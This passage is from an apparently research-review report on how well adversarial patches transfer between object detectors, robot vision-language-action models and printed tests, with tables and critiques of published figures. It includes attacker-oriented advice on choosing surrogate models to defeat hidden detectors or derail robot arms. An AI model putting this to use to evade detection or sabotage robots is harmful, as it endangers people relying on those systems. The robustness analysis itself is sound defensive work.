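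*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) uses only one surrogate, a public CLIP model. Its universal targeted attack relies on written descriptions of the target class instead of the target model's training data. The paper reports consistently high success across 85 models and four datasets. It also includes tests on commercial services. This attack is also a different kind of test from a confined, visible patch.

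*Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests an actual patch against models that describe infrared images. The patch is a grid of curved lines in a thermally distinct material, and one patch worsened classification, captions and answers to questions. Hu and colleagues claim "measurable cross-model transfer". However, most of the attack relies on querying the target model and reading its internal image features, though not its weights, so success rates on that model don't measure transfer. They acknowledge that this access makes the attack easier than one on a service that returns only text, which they leave for future work.

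### Robot models

A vision-language-action model receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot arm. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest held-out test of universal patches on these models. They optimised a 50-pixel square patch, covering 5% of the camera image, on versions of OpenVLA, an open robot model, then pasted it into the camera view of models not used in the optimisation. They tested it on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four families of tasks and 100 attempts at each. They placed the patch where it would not hide the objects the robot had to handle, which removes one common source of inflated results.

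The experiment used two patches, one made on an OpenVLA model trained on simulated tasks from LIBERO and the other on an OpenVLA model trained on recordings of real robots. The table gives the percentage of tasks each target completed.

| Held-out target | No patch | Patch from the simulation-trained surrogate | Patch from the real-robot surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-oft-w (one model, all task families) | 98.25 | 5.75 | 40.25 |
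| OpenVLA-oft (a separate model per family) | 97.00 | 43.50 | 61.50 |
| π0 | 92.00 | 86.00 | 83.50 |

The first two targets are versions of OpenVLA that other researchers had fine-tuned with an improved recipe, so they are related to the surrogate. π0 has a different backbone and different training data, and it produces actions differently. The patch that cut OpenVLA-oft-w from 98.25% to 5.75% lowered π0's score by only 6 points.

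Shared training data seems to matter as well as shared ancestry. The simulation-trained surrogate had learned from LIBERO's long tasks, and on those tasks the patch cut the separate OpenVLA-oft model's success rate from 94% to 3%. On the other three task families, the same patch left success rates between 43% and 66%.

Lu and colleagues tested a noise patch only on OpenVLA, where it lowered success from 76.5% to 71.7%. Without the same control for π0, its 6-point drop could be largely what any distracting square would cause. Even if a noise patch did no harm to π0, the transfer ratio would be about 0.08, which is the 6-point drop on π0 divided by the 71.2-point gap between the noise patch and the optimised patch on OpenVLA. With one of the older comparison patches, made on the real-robot surrogate, π0 succeeded 93.5% of the time, more often than with no patch. Differences of a few points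 in this table therefore deserve little weight.

A patch's success on the surrogate was also a poor guide to how well it transferred. One older patch, again made with the real-robot surrogate, cut OpenVLA's task success rate to zero but left OpenVLA-oft's at 84.5%. Lu and colleagues' patch was slightly weaker on OpenVLA, which still completed 2.75% of tasks, but much stronger on OpenVLA-oft, which completed 61.5%. Lu and colleagues think the older method ties the patch to one model because it optimises the robot's actions directly. Their method mainly pushes the surrogate's image features away from their normal values.

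They support this choice with a short argument. Suppose that the target's image features are roughly a linear function of the surrogate's, given by a matrix $A$, and that the patch changes the leftover error by at most $\varepsilon$. If the patch moves the surrogate's features by $\Delta z$, then it moves the target's features by $\Delta g$, where

$$\|\Delta g\|_2 \ \ge\ \sigma_{\min}(A)\,\|\Delta z\|_2 - \varepsilon$$

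Here $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is the smallest factor by which $A$ can scale any direction. As long as that factor is not close to zero, a large enough change in the surrogate's features must also change the target's. In the paper's measurements, a linear map explained only about 65% of the variation in the target's features, and if $A$ maps even one direction to zero, the inequality guarantees nothing. The inequality also applies to features, not to the arm's movements. Still, it plausibly explains why the patch affects related models most, since a fine-tuned copy represents images much as the original does.

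Patch size mattered as much here as in Brown and colleagues' test. With the real-robot surrogate, OpenVLA-oft completed 79.75% of tasks when the patch filled 3% of the image, 61.5% at 5%, 39% at 7% and 20.75% at 10%. On OpenVLA, the 5% patch was already so effective that a larger one could add almost nothing.

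## How well do patches transfer between object detectors in digital tests?

A patch made on one object detector usually harms other detectors more than a plain grey square does, but the extra harm varies widely between pairs of detectors. Recent versions of YOLO are vulnerable to patches made on one another, but patches made on YOLOv2 barely affect them. Results for transformer detectors conflict.

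### DPatch

In *DPATCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) claimed "great transferability" between Faster R-CNN and YOLO. Their patch is a small square, 40 pixels wide by default, placed in the top-left corner of the picture rather than over the objects it hides. They optimised it so that the detector treats that corner as the only region containing anything. They also show a photograph in which the original toaster sticker leaves Faster R-CNN's detections intact, which fits Brown and colleagues' guess about detectors.

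The table gives mAP on the Pascal VOC 2007 test set, which has 20 object classes.

| Detector | No patch | Own untargeted patch | Own targeted patch | Patch made on the other detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 75.10 | 2.90 | 0.98 | 1.72 |
| YOLO | 65.70 | 0.00 | 1.85 | 0.02 |

Liu and colleagues used no control patch, but this matters less than usual because a small square in the corner rarely covers an object. The scores are harder to accept. A patch made on Faster R-CNN harmed YOLO more than YOLO's own targeted patch did, and the transferred patch reduced either detector's score almost to zero. The average of 0.00 reported for YOLO is also wrong, since the 20 class scores listed with it average 3.4. Changing the images used to make the patch weakened it far more than changing the detector did. Patches made with the COCO dataset left Faster R-CNN at 28.00 and YOLO at 24.34.

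The experiment therefore supports the claim that a corner patch can transfer between these two detectors, but it covers only this pair and very few patches. In later tests with patches on people, transfer between YOLO and Faster R-CNN was much less complete.

### Eight detectors and a grey square

Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) ran a broader test with proper controls in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*. They made patches on YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and two versions of Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone. The C4 version proposes regions from features at one resolution, and the FPN version uses features at several. The researchers also retrained all four detectors from scratch, which gave eight targets.

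They optimised each patch $P$ on 10,000 COCO photographs of people by minimising

$$L(P) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i} \big(\max(0,\ 1 + s_i)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $s_i$ is the detector's score for candidate box $i$ after the program pastes the patch onto every person in the picture, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over photographs and over random changes of lighting, size and angle. A positive score means the detector counts the box as holding an object. The loss sums over only the boxes that score above −1, so boxes already far below the detection threshold do not affect the optimisation. A small added penalty keeps the patch smooth.

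The table shows average precision for "person". The last column, which Wu and colleagues did not compute, is the mean over all eight targets, including the retrained ones.

| Patch | Faster R-CNN C4 | Faster R-CNN FPN | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | Mean of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | 82.2 | 63.6 | 81.6 | 75.5 |
| Plain grey | 45.9 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 65.6 | 51.8 |
| Made on Faster R-CNN C4 | 24.5 | 31.4 | 37.9 | 57.6 | 37.3 |
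| Made on Faster R-CNN FPN | 20.9 | 23.5 | 22.6 | 40.2 | 25.1 |
| Made on YOLOv2 | 21.1 | 21.5 | 10.7 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| Made on YOLOv3 | 28.3 | 31.5 | 20.0 | 17.8 | 25.7 |
| Made on YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and retrained FPN | 21.1 | 24.2 | 13.4 | 29.8 | 21.2 |

Wu and colleagues report that every patch lowered every detector's score by at least 29%. But the grey square alone lowered the scores of the two Faster R-CNN models by about 40%, so the 29% figure is weak evidence that the patterns themselves had an effect.

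They also conclude that YOLO patches transfer well to Faster R-CNN and that Faster R-CNN patches work poorly on YOLO. With grey as the control, the YOLOv2 patch has a transfer ratio of 0.66 on C4 and 0.76 on FPN, which supports the first claim. The second claim holds for the C4 patch, which has ratios of 0.47 on YOLOv2 and 0.37 on YOLOv3. It does not hold for the FPN patch, which removed about as many points from each YOLO model as from its own surrogate (a ratio of 0.96 in both cases). The FPN patch looks poor only because the YOLOv2 patch was stronger on almost every target. The YOLOv2 patch was stronger even on FPN (21.5 against 23.5), so the FPN patch was evidently far from the best possible patch for its own surrogate.

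The ranking of patches made on several detectors at once also needs correcting. Wu and colleagues rank these ensemble patches above the Faster R-CNN patches and below the YOLO ones, but only the YOLOv2 patch does better than the ensembles. It averages 18.1 over the eight targets, where lower is better, while the three ensembles average between 21.2 and 23.7. The YOLOv3 patch does worse than all three, at 25.7. The best single surrogate therefore gave better results than combining several, although an attacker could not know in advance which surrogate that would be.

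Retraining a detector can affect transfer as much as replacing it with a different one. Wu and colleagues say that all patches transferred well to the retrained version of their surrogate, but the YOLOv3 patch is an exception. It left the original YOLOv3 at 17.8 and the retrained one at 36.1, a transfer ratio of 0.45. The YOLOv2 patch did better on the retrained YOLOv3, bringing it down to 25.7. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger gap for TOG, an older attack that makes faint changes to a whole image. TOG cut one implementation of YOLOv3 from 78.72 to 1.88 mAP, but another only from 75.84 to 59.47.

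Wu and colleagues also tried their patches on six further detectors and found large performance losses on all of them. They present this as transfer across backbones, but three of the six use the same ResNet-50 backbone as the Faster R-CNN surrogates, and the other three use deeper networks from the same family.

### 280 patches on 28 real-time detectors

The largest test of this kind is by Bayer, Münch and colleagues (2024), in *Network Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-Time Object Detection*. They optimised ten patches on the INRIA pedestrian photographs for each of 28 real-time detectors, then tested all 280 patches on every detector. The detectors fall into six groups: YOLOv7, YOLOv8, YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLO-NAS (whose layout came from an automated search) and RT-DETR, a fast transformer detector and the only one outside the YOLO family. All had official weights trained on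 COCO.

The loss was a weighted sum of three terms:

$$L = \lambda_s L_s + \lambda_v L_v + \lambda_m L_m$$

$L_s$ penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and $L_v$ penalises colours outside the valid range. $L_m$ is the detector's score for the patched image, which the optimisation lowers. $L_m$ differs between architectures because they do not all produce the same scores.

| Surrogate | Score that the patch pushes down |
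|---|---|
| YOLOv7 | Highest objectness over all candidate boxes |
| YOLOv8, YOLOv9, YOLO-NAS, RT-DETR | Highest class score over all boxes |
| YOLOv10 | Highest class score from one output head plus the highest from the other |

YOLOv10 trains with two heads, one that may assign several boxes to an object and one that assigns a single box. Only the single-box head runs in normal use, so the detector needs no non-maximum suppression. Bayer and colleagues use each score before it is squeezed between 0 and 1. Their loss depends only on the highest-scoring box in each head, whereas Wu and colleagues' loss sums over many boxes. When that box's score falls below another's, the optimisation starts lowering the other.

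They centred a square patch on each person's box, with sides three quarters as long as the box's shorter side. On a box 2.5 times as tall as it is wide, the patch covers a little over a fifth of the area. They then subtracted the mAP with patches from the mAP without them. They call the result the relative drop, but it is an absolute difference, so a detector with a higher starting mAP can show a larger drop. They recorded the effect of grey and noise squares separately and did not subtract it.

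The results are shown in a heatmap of surrogates against targets, with brighter cells for larger drops. The colours are too imprecise to calculate a transfer ratio, but they show which surrogates produced more effective patches. Patches made on YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 caused the largest drops, while those made on YOLO-NAS, RT-DETR and the two smallest YOLOv8 models, n and s, caused the smallest. Within a group, patches made on larger models usually worked better, with exceptions such as YOLOv7-e6e. Attackers can use this finding because they can choose the surrogate even when the target is hidden.

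The paper gives weaker evidence for its claims about which detectors are most robust. Bayer and colleagues conclude that YOLO-NAS is robust against the patches and that YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 are the most robust. A robust detector would appear as a dark row on their heatmap, because patches from every surrogate would have little effect on it. But the dark area they describe for YOLO-NAS and RT-DETR is a block of columns, which means that these models made poor patches. If anything, their text on YOLO-NAS as a target counts against its robustness, because patches from almost every other group hurt it more than its own did. Its row might still be fairly dark compared with others, but their description doesn't establish that.

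Large YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 models resisted patches from the other groups, but small ones did not. YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 also produced the strongest patches, so the matrix shows that they withstand patches made on other detectors, not patches in general. An attacker who expects a recent YOLO model can use another recent YOLO model as the surrogate.

Squares of exactly mid-grey seemed to harm every detector. Bayer and colleagues suspect this is a side effect of training, where software often uses this grey to pad images and fill gaps when it joins several photographs into one. Detectors may have learned that such areas contain no objects. Nobody tested this by retraining a detector with a different filler colour. If the explanation is right, a mid-grey control does more than cover part of a person, and subtracting its effect understates how much a patch's pattern adds. *Higher-Order Adversarial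 Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, a later paper by the same group, averages over 11 shades of grey, so its control depends less on any one shade.

### From YOLOv10 to other recent versions, and from YOLOv2

That later study made patches on YOLOv10b and tested them on 21 detectors from YOLOv9 to YOLOv12. The researchers trained YOLOv10b to withstand a first set of patches, made new patches against this hardened surrogate, and repeated the cycle. When they hardened each model against only the latest patches, second-round patches hurt the 21 ordinary detectors clearly more than first-round patches did. This advantage faded in later rounds, and it faded quickly with three patches per round. When they hardened each model against the patches from all earlier rounds, later patches tended to transfer better, though unevenly. The researchers suggest that repeated hardening makes the surrogate's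 internal activations less like those of an ordinary detector. They report the mean and standard deviation over the 21 targets but no figures for individual detectors.

*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) reports results for individual detectors, but for a different kind of pattern, camouflage made of flat-coloured cells. Each pixel takes the colour of the nearest of 256 points, and the optimisation can move the points but not change the colours. The researchers made patterns on YOLOv10b in five colour palettes and used them to replace all the clothing on computer-generated people. They measured the fall in average precision on YOLOv9 to YOLOv12, compared with random patterns in the same colours.

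Average precision fell by a mean of about 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1, ranging from 0.18 on YOLOv9e to 0.51 on YOLOv10s. On the surrogate itself, the fall averaged 0.36 with the original backgrounds and 0.44 with replaced ones, so the transfer ratio is between 0.85 and 1.04. Measuring the falls as absolute differences affects the ranking of detectors. The smallest models scored about 20 points lower than the largest even with random patterns, so their scores had less room to fall, and their smaller falls are not good evidence of robustness.

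The 0.37 is large mostly because of how much the pattern covers. When the researchers optimised similar patterns on INRIA photographs and pasted them as ordinary squares onto people in COCO photographs, average precision fell by only 0.02 to 0.06. The clothing test is entirely synthetic, but it has the right kind of control, random cells in the same colours that cover the same area and look much the same to a person.

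Patches made on YOLOv2 do much worse on these newer detectors. *AdvSerial* compares its own patch with seven earlier ones, all made on YOLOv2, using rendered people seen from a raised camera. The table shows recall, the share of people the detector still finds, for T-SEA and two others. Lower recall means a stronger patch.

| Patch made on YOLOv2 | Recall on YOLOv8n (%) | Recall on YOLOv10n (%) | Recall on YOLOv12n (%) |
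|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | 92.00 | 96.65 | 95.43 |
| T-SEA | 95.43 | 97.62 | 94.67 |
| AdvSerial | 63.81 | 67.05 | 92.38 |

The older patches hide almost nobody from the newer detectors. Their designers made them for people seen from roughly eye level, but that explains only part of the weakness. In the same kind of test, T-SEA still hid 46% of people from YOLOv2, while a grey square hid 13%. The patch optimised for this viewpoint transfers to two of the newer detectors but has little effect on YOLOv12n. YOLOv12 relies more on attention than its predecessors, which may contribute to this, but one small model is not enough to tell.

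This agrees with Bayer and colleagues' finding that large YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 models resist patches from older groups. A surrogate's age may therefore matter as much as its family, but none of these tests separates the effect of age from the effects of training recipe and size.

### Between YOLO and Faster R-CNN

The success rates of 4% to 30% quoted earlier for YOLO patches on Faster R-CNN come from AdvSerial's transfer matrix. They conflict with another table in the same paper, which lists all its patches as made on YOLOv2. In that table, AdvSerial has a 79% success rate on Faster R-CNN, compared with 20% to 30% for the older patches and 6% for a grey square. Perhaps the 79% belongs to a patch made on Faster R-CNN, or the two tests differ in some unstated way. Until someone resolves this, neither the matrix figures nor the 79% are safe to use for AdvSerial itself.

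*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) also claims strong transfer in both directions between YOLO models and Faster R-CNN, in tests on INRIA and COCO. Wu and colleagues' table is still the better guide because it has a control for every target. In that table, transfer from YOLOv2 to Faster R-CNN is about two thirds to three quarters, close to the 0.69 that T-SEA reached on other photographs.

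### Transformer detectors

Transformer detectors have had mixed results as surrogates. In Bayer and colleagues' study, RT-DETR produced some of the worst patches. In AdvSerial's tests, however, a patch made on Deformable DETR, a faster-training successor to DETR, succeeded on 74% to 75% of trials against YOLO models, while patches made on YOLO models succeeded on 16% to 62% of trials against Deformable DETR.

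The studies differ in their losses, their target detectors and the way people wear the patch. Patches trained on RT-DETR did not work well even on RT-DETR, and most other groups made better ones. This suggests that the training recipe failed to optimise the patch properly for this architecture, and a patch that is weak on its own surrogate has little effect to transfer. Poor optimisation would also explain why YOLO-NAS did badly as a surrogate although it is not a transformer.

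Winter and colleagues provide the most systematic recent comparison of how well attacks transfer to transformer-based detectors, though none of their attacks is a patch. They tested seven detectors and concluded that modern attacks transfer poorly to transformer-based ones. The table shows the percentage of mAP that four of the seven lost to three attacks generated using YOLOv3. EBAD makes detectors mislabel objects, OSFD distorts the image features they rely on, and PhantomSponges adds false detections.

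| Target | Backbone | EBAD | OSFD | PhantomSponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | ResNet-50, convolutional | 39.0 | 92.6 | 18.8 |
| DETR | ResNet-50, convolutional | 53.9 | 89.5 | 18.4 |
| Mask R-CNN | Swin-T, transformer | 17.1 | 85.5 | 10.9 |
| DINO | Swin-L, transformer | 4.5 | 27.3 | 2.3 |

These numbers don't support such a broad conclusion. DETR, a transformer detector, fares no better than FCOS, a purely convolutional detector with the same backbone. Only DINO, a later relative of DETR with a large transformer backbone, resists all three attacks. Mask R-CNN with a smaller transformer backbone resists EBAD fairly well but OSFD hardly at all. The backbone therefore seems to matter more than whether the detector finds objects with a transformer. This fits with DINO's loss rising from 27.3% to 40.2% when OSFD used that Mask R-CNN as its surrogate. But DINO also has the largest backbone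 and the highest starting score of the seven detectors, and the comparison doesn't show which of these protects it.

Winter and colleagues excluded patches because their study judged attacks by how little the image changes, while a patch is judged by its size and visibility. OSFD changes no pixel by more than about 7 of 255 brightness levels. A patch can change its pixels completely and also covers part of the object, so it could succeed on a detector that resists faint noise. However, EBAD and OSFD compute a new perturbation for every image, whereas a universal patch stays the same across images. PhantomSponges is the only universal attack in the group, but it is designed to leave real detections in place, which partly explains the small losses it causes.

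These results are useful for guessing which detectors share weaknesses, but they are little help in estimating how often a patch would work. They agree with the classifier tests, in which patches made on convolutional networks lowered the accuracy of two transformers by only about 2 points. The missing test is a comparison of a universal patch with a grey square of the same size on a detector like DINO.

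Transformer detectors, like transformer classifiers, are vulnerable to patches developed directly on the target model. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* reports that a patch search using the target's own scores substantially suppressed YOLOS, a transformer detector, though less than it suppressed the convolutional detectors in the same study.

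## What happens when the images or the training data change?

A patch keeps some of its effect on photographs unlike those used to make it, but changing the photographs can weaken it more than changing the detector does. Researchers know much less about how patches affect detectors trained on different data, because most patch studies test detectors trained on one dataset, COCO.

"Cross-dataset transfer" can refer to a change in the images or in the training data, but *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) separates these as "cross-image" and "cross-training-dataset" transfer. An attack on a real system would usually involve both changes, since the owner has their own cameras and training data.

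### New photographs, same detectors

Huang and colleagues made patches with YOLOv5 on INRIA's training photographs, then tested them on 1,684 COCO images of people in settings from sports grounds to forests and on 559 images from security-camera footage. The table gives mAP on their usual scale, where every detector scores 100 without a patch.

| Test images | Patch | YOLOv5 (surrogate) | Mean of the unseen detectors |
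|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA | AdvPatch | 13.39 | 48.25 |
| INRIA | T-SEA | 1.37 | 19.59 |
| COCO people | AdvPatch | 45.83 | 52.54 |
| COCO people | T-SEA | 37.28 | 38.87 |
| Security cameras | AdvPatch | 38.07 | 34.08 |
| Security cameras | T-SEA | 38.71 | 19.91 |

On INRIA, T-SEA's patch loses 18 points of effect when the detector changes. It loses 36 points when the detector stays the same and the photographs change to COCO, and 37.5 when both change, which is much less than the sum of the two separate losses. The patch's exceptional strength on YOLOv5 seems to have depended on both INRIA's photographs and YOLOv5's weights, so changing either one removes much of it. Liu and colleagues' corner patches also lost far more from a change of images than from a change of detector.

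T-SEA's lead over AdvPatch also shrinks. On the surrogate detector, it falls from 12 points on INRIA to 8.5 on COCO and disappears on the security footage. On unseen detectors, T-SEA keeps about half of its lead, 14 points out of 29.

The security-camera results are odd because both patches harm the unseen detectors more than the surrogate, and AdvPatch harms the unseen detectors more on this footage than on the kind of photograph it was made for. A patch should not work better on unfamiliar images, so the people in this footage are probably easier to hide with any pattern, perhaps because they are small or blurred. If so, the close match between T-SEA's 19.59 on INRIA and 19.91 on the footage is a coincidence, and does not mean that the patch transferred without loss.

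A grey-square result on COCO would settle this, but Huang and colleagues report grey results only for INRIA, where the square left YOLOv5 at 81.86. If grey did the same harm on COCO, T-SEA's transfer ratio from INRIA to COCO on YOLOv5 would be (81.86 − 37.28) / (81.86 − 1.37), or about 0.55. If grey did more harm on COCO, the ratio would be lower.

A second test by Bayer and colleagues suggests that it would be lower. They tested the 280 patches they had made with INRIA on COCO images of people. Squares of random noise, which had a negligible effect on INRIA, lowered mAP much more on COCO. (The same seems true of their grey squares, though the sentence reporting it is unclear.) The optimised patches also lowered mAP more on COCO, and they conclude that the effect transfers to an entirely different dataset. But some of the larger drop must come from covering people, since noise caused a larger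 drop too.

The ranking of surrogates is more reliable because every patch covers the same area. Patches made on YOLO-NAS, RT-DETR and the two smallest YOLOv8 models were again much less effective than the rest. However, the YOLOv7 detectors were much more sensitive to patches on COCO than on INRIA, so a detector that looks robust on one set of images may not be robust on another.

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* reports the opposite result, that attacks are generally more effective on INRIA than on COCO. Both papers attribute their results to COCO's more complex scenes, but that can't fully explain opposite findings. A possible explanation, which neither paper tested, is that both effects are real. COCO has many small and partly hidden people, so covering them with anything removes more detections, but a pattern shrunk to fit a small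 person loses the detail it relies on. The total drop in detections could therefore be larger on COCO even though the pattern itself contributes less.

Wu and colleagues tested transfer in the other direction, from COCO to smaller datasets. Their patches caused large losses of average precision in two Faster R-CNN detectors on images of people from Pascal VOC 2007 and INRIA. This is probably the easier direction, because 10,000 varied COCO photographs already include many scenes like those in INRIA. For their test with printed posters, they also trained one YOLOv2 patch on INRIA instead of COCO. It often succeeded against YOLOv2 but transferred less well to other detectors. This is evidence from only one patch, but it suggests that training on a narrow set of images can also make a patch more dependent on its surrogate.

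### Other kinds of object

A patch made to hide one class of object may also be used on another. Wu and colleagues made separate patches to hide people, horses and buses and tested each on all 20 VOC classes. The table gives average precision for four classes. The last column, which the paper does not include, is the mean over all 20.

| Patch | Person | Horse | Bus | Television | Mean of 20 classes |
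|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 84.5 | 82.9 | 75.4 | 75.4 |
| Plain grey | 35.8 | 22.7 | 26.9 | 61.8 | 18.0 |
| Made for people | 5.5 | 8.3 | 13.5 | 12.4 | 5.3 |
| Made for horses | 16.0 | 27.9 | 26.4 | 35.3 | 15.9 |
| Made for buses | 16.0 | 20.8 | 18.4 | 29.5 | 14.5 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that patches trained to suppress one class also suppress many others. Most of the suppression comes from covering the object, since the grey patch alone lowers the mean from 75.4 to 18.0. The patch made for people suppresses all 20 classes more than grey does, but the bus patch does so for 13 and the horse patch for 10, which is no better than chance. The horse patch suppresses horses less than grey does.

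Wu and colleagues suggest that the person patch works so broadly because people appear alongside most other classes. The number of training images may matter as well, since COCO has far more photographs of people than of horses or buses. The person patch hides horses much better than the horse patch does, so the horse patch was evidently far from the best possible one. (Grey barely affects televisions, presumably because a television with a grey rectangle in the middle still looks like a television.)

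### Targets that learned from other data

Most evidence on this question comes from faint changes to whole images. *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (2017) attacked pairs of detectors with the same architecture but different training sets. One pair consisted of two Faster R-CNN models with the same backbone, the first trained on Pascal VOC 2007 and the second on VOC 2007 and 2012 together. Perturbations made on the second model lowered the first one's mAP from 58.70 to 13.14, and perturbations made on the first lowered the second one's to 22.15. The transfer was strong, but the second model's training set included all of the first's.

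In *An Empirical Study on Cross-Data Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Object Detectors*, Staff, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained detectors on image sets with varying amounts of overlap, including none, and attacked them with TOG. According to Bayer and colleagues' summary, the attack transferred better between models that shared more training data.

Manasut, Ibtasham and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Transferability of TOG Adversarial Attacks in YOLO Models*, ran a larger test on images of ships. They trained six YOLO models on each of seven combinations of three ship datasets, then used each of the 42 models to attack all 42, for a total of 1,764 attacks. The attack makes a detector report ships that are not there and changes no pixel by more than 8 of 255 brightness levels. They measured the share of its mAP that each target lost.

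The next table covers surrogates trained on a single dataset. The first two columns of figures are published means, in per cent. The last column was calculated from those means for this report, and it includes each surrogate's attack on itself.

| Surrogate trained on | Loss, all targets | Loss, targets sharing no ship images | Loss, targets sharing ship images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABOships-PLUS | 13.5 | 2.2 | 21.9 |
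| SeaShips | 5.7 | 6.4 | 5.2 |
| SMD-Plus | 9.1 | 7.4 | 10.3 |

Sharing training data with the target seems to help a surrogate's patches a lot for ABOships-PLUS, a little for SMD-Plus and not at all for SeaShips, but this comparison is skewed because some targets fail more easily than others. ABOships-PLUS consists mostly of small ships that blend into the background, and Manasut and colleagues found that any target trained on it lost more mAP under attack. Every target that shares data with an ABOships-PLUS surrogate therefore fails easily, which could exaggerate the benefit of sharing. For the other two surrogates, some of the targets that fail easily share no data with the surrogate, which hides part of any benefit. A fairer comparison would fix the target and change only the surrogate's training data.

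The study also found that surrogates trained on all three datasets produced stronger attacks on average than those trained on one, with losses of 11.2% and 9.4% respectively. When Manasut and colleagues kept only pairs with no shared ship data, surrogates trained on two datasets did no better than those trained on one. More data may therefore have helped mainly by making it more likely that the surrogate was trained on some of the same images as the target. The paper also compares YOLO versions with and without overlap, but the numbers of attacks in the two groups appear to be swapped, which makes that comparison less reliable.

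Attacks do not always transfer better between classifiers that share more training data. *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (2021) controlled how many images and classes two classifiers shared. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, transfer rose with the share of common data (correlation 0.32). On CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs, it fell (correlation −0.43), and attacks succeeded more often with no shared data than with complete overlap. The paper gives no theory for this result. Overlap may have such a weak effect that other differences between two training runs can outweigh it.

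### How much of this applies to patches

Faint perturbations and patches are both computed from a surrogate's gradients, so if training data shapes what a detector responds to, it should affect both. The size of the effect may be quite different, though, because the ship attack fits a faint perturbation to each image separately, while a universal patch has to work on many images.

Wu and colleagues ran one of the few direct tests with patches. They made patches on detectors trained on COCO and tested them on INRIA photographs against detectors trained on Pascal VOC. The patches still caused large losses, so training a target on different data doesn't necessarily protect it. The VOC-trained detectors were less robust than the COCO-trained ones, but VOC is a much smaller dataset, and detectors trained on it may be easier to disrupt with any patch. Separating that weakness from transfer would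 require subtracting the effect of a grey square on each detector.

Lu and colleagues' robot experiment comes closer to holding the target fixed. The patch made on the simulation-trained surrogate degraded the simulation-trained OpenVLA-oft-w far more than the patch made on the real-robot surrogate did. Both surrogates were versions of OpenVLA, so the difference in their training data is the most likely cause. This is good evidence that a patch transfers better when the surrogate's training data matches the target's, at least for robot controllers.

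### Why shared COCO weights matter

Bayer and colleagues' 28 detectors were all trained on COCO, as were all the detectors in Wu and colleagues' main table, including those they retrained. This is probably largely because developers publish COCO weights for free, while training dozens of detectors is expensive. Manasut and colleagues chose their YOLO versions partly because COCO weights were available, and all 42 of their models started from such weights.

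Most published tests across architectures change the detector's design but use detectors trained to recognise people from the same photographs, labelled by the same rules. If shared data helps a patch to transfer, these tests overstate how well it would work on a detector trained on a company's private images. The published rates are more relevant to a target that uses its COCO weights unchanged.

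Many real systems probably fall between these cases, starting from COCO weights and training further on the owner's images. The ship study gives some idea of what happens then. The attack transferred poorly between models that shared COCO but no ship images, with average losses of 2% to 7%. Shared pretraining was evidently not enough to make this attack strong, though the attack was also fairly weak on many pairs that shared ship images.

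A direct test would train the same detector twice, on two non-overlapping sets of photographs of people, then make a patch using one copy and compare it with a grey square on the other. The closest tests from 2025 and 2026 each leave out part of this. The ship study and the study of 60 deepfake detectors used whole-image attacks. The robot experiment measured completed tasks and had no grey or noise control on the unseen targets.

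## How much transfer is left after a patch is printed and photographed?

A printed patch can still fool a detector it was not made on, but less often than a digital copy does. In the largest set of photographs, printed patches made on Faster R-CNN caused one other detector to report their target class in 5% of pictures and another in none. These rates were lower than the digital ones partly because the patches were much smaller in the photographs than in the digital test.

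### Sixty patches and twenty photographers

For *APRICOT*, researchers at MITRE made patches for appearing attacks on three detectors trained on COCO: Faster R-CNN and the one-stage detectors SSD and RetinaNet. They optimised a round and a square patch on each detector for each of ten target classes, including apple, cat, person and suitcase. During optimisation they pasted the patches into random COCO pictures at any rotation and a wide range of sizes.

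They printed all 60 patches ten inches wide on matte card. Twenty volunteers then photographed the patches in public places with their phones, choosing the distance, angle and composition themselves, and took 1,011 pictures in total. The card is bent in about a quarter of the pictures. Each volunteer received three patches, so each patch apparently had only one photographer, and its score partly reflects how that person took pictures.

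A photograph counts as a success if it contains at least one fooling event, a detection that overlaps the patch. The researchers discarded boxes more than twice the size of the patch, which excludes a large bench underneath it but not a small object beside it. For the digital comparison, they pasted each patch into 15 COCO photographs. The table gives success rates in per cent for the 20 patches made on Faster R-CNN.

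| Tested on | Targeted, digital | Targeted, printed | Untargeted, digital | Untargeted, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (surrogate) | 50 | 17 | 89 | 43 |
| RetinaNet | 37 | 5 | 84 | 34 |
| SSD | 4 | 0 | 64 | 15 |

Printing appears to reduce targeted transfer more than untargeted transfer. RetinaNet's targeted rate is about three quarters of the surrogate's in the digital test and less than a third in the photographs. Its untargeted rate is 94% of the surrogate's in the digital test and 79% in the photographs.

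### How much of the fall comes from patch size

The digital patches covered 5% to 25% of the image, while the printed ones generally covered about 2%. On Faster R-CNN, the digital patches produced their target class in 7% of images when they covered less than a tenth of the picture, 64% when they covered between a tenth and a fifth, and 83% when they were larger. Only a third of the digital images had patches covering less than a tenth of the picture, compared with 333 of the 344 photographs.

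*APRICOT* also reports results by patch size, which allows a fairer comparison. The next table gives results, in per cent, only for patches that filled less than a tenth of the picture.

| Tested on | Targeted, digital | Targeted, printed | Untargeted, digital | Untargeted, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (surrogate) | 7 | 15 | 80 | 41 |
| RetinaNet | 5 | 4 | 70 | 34 |
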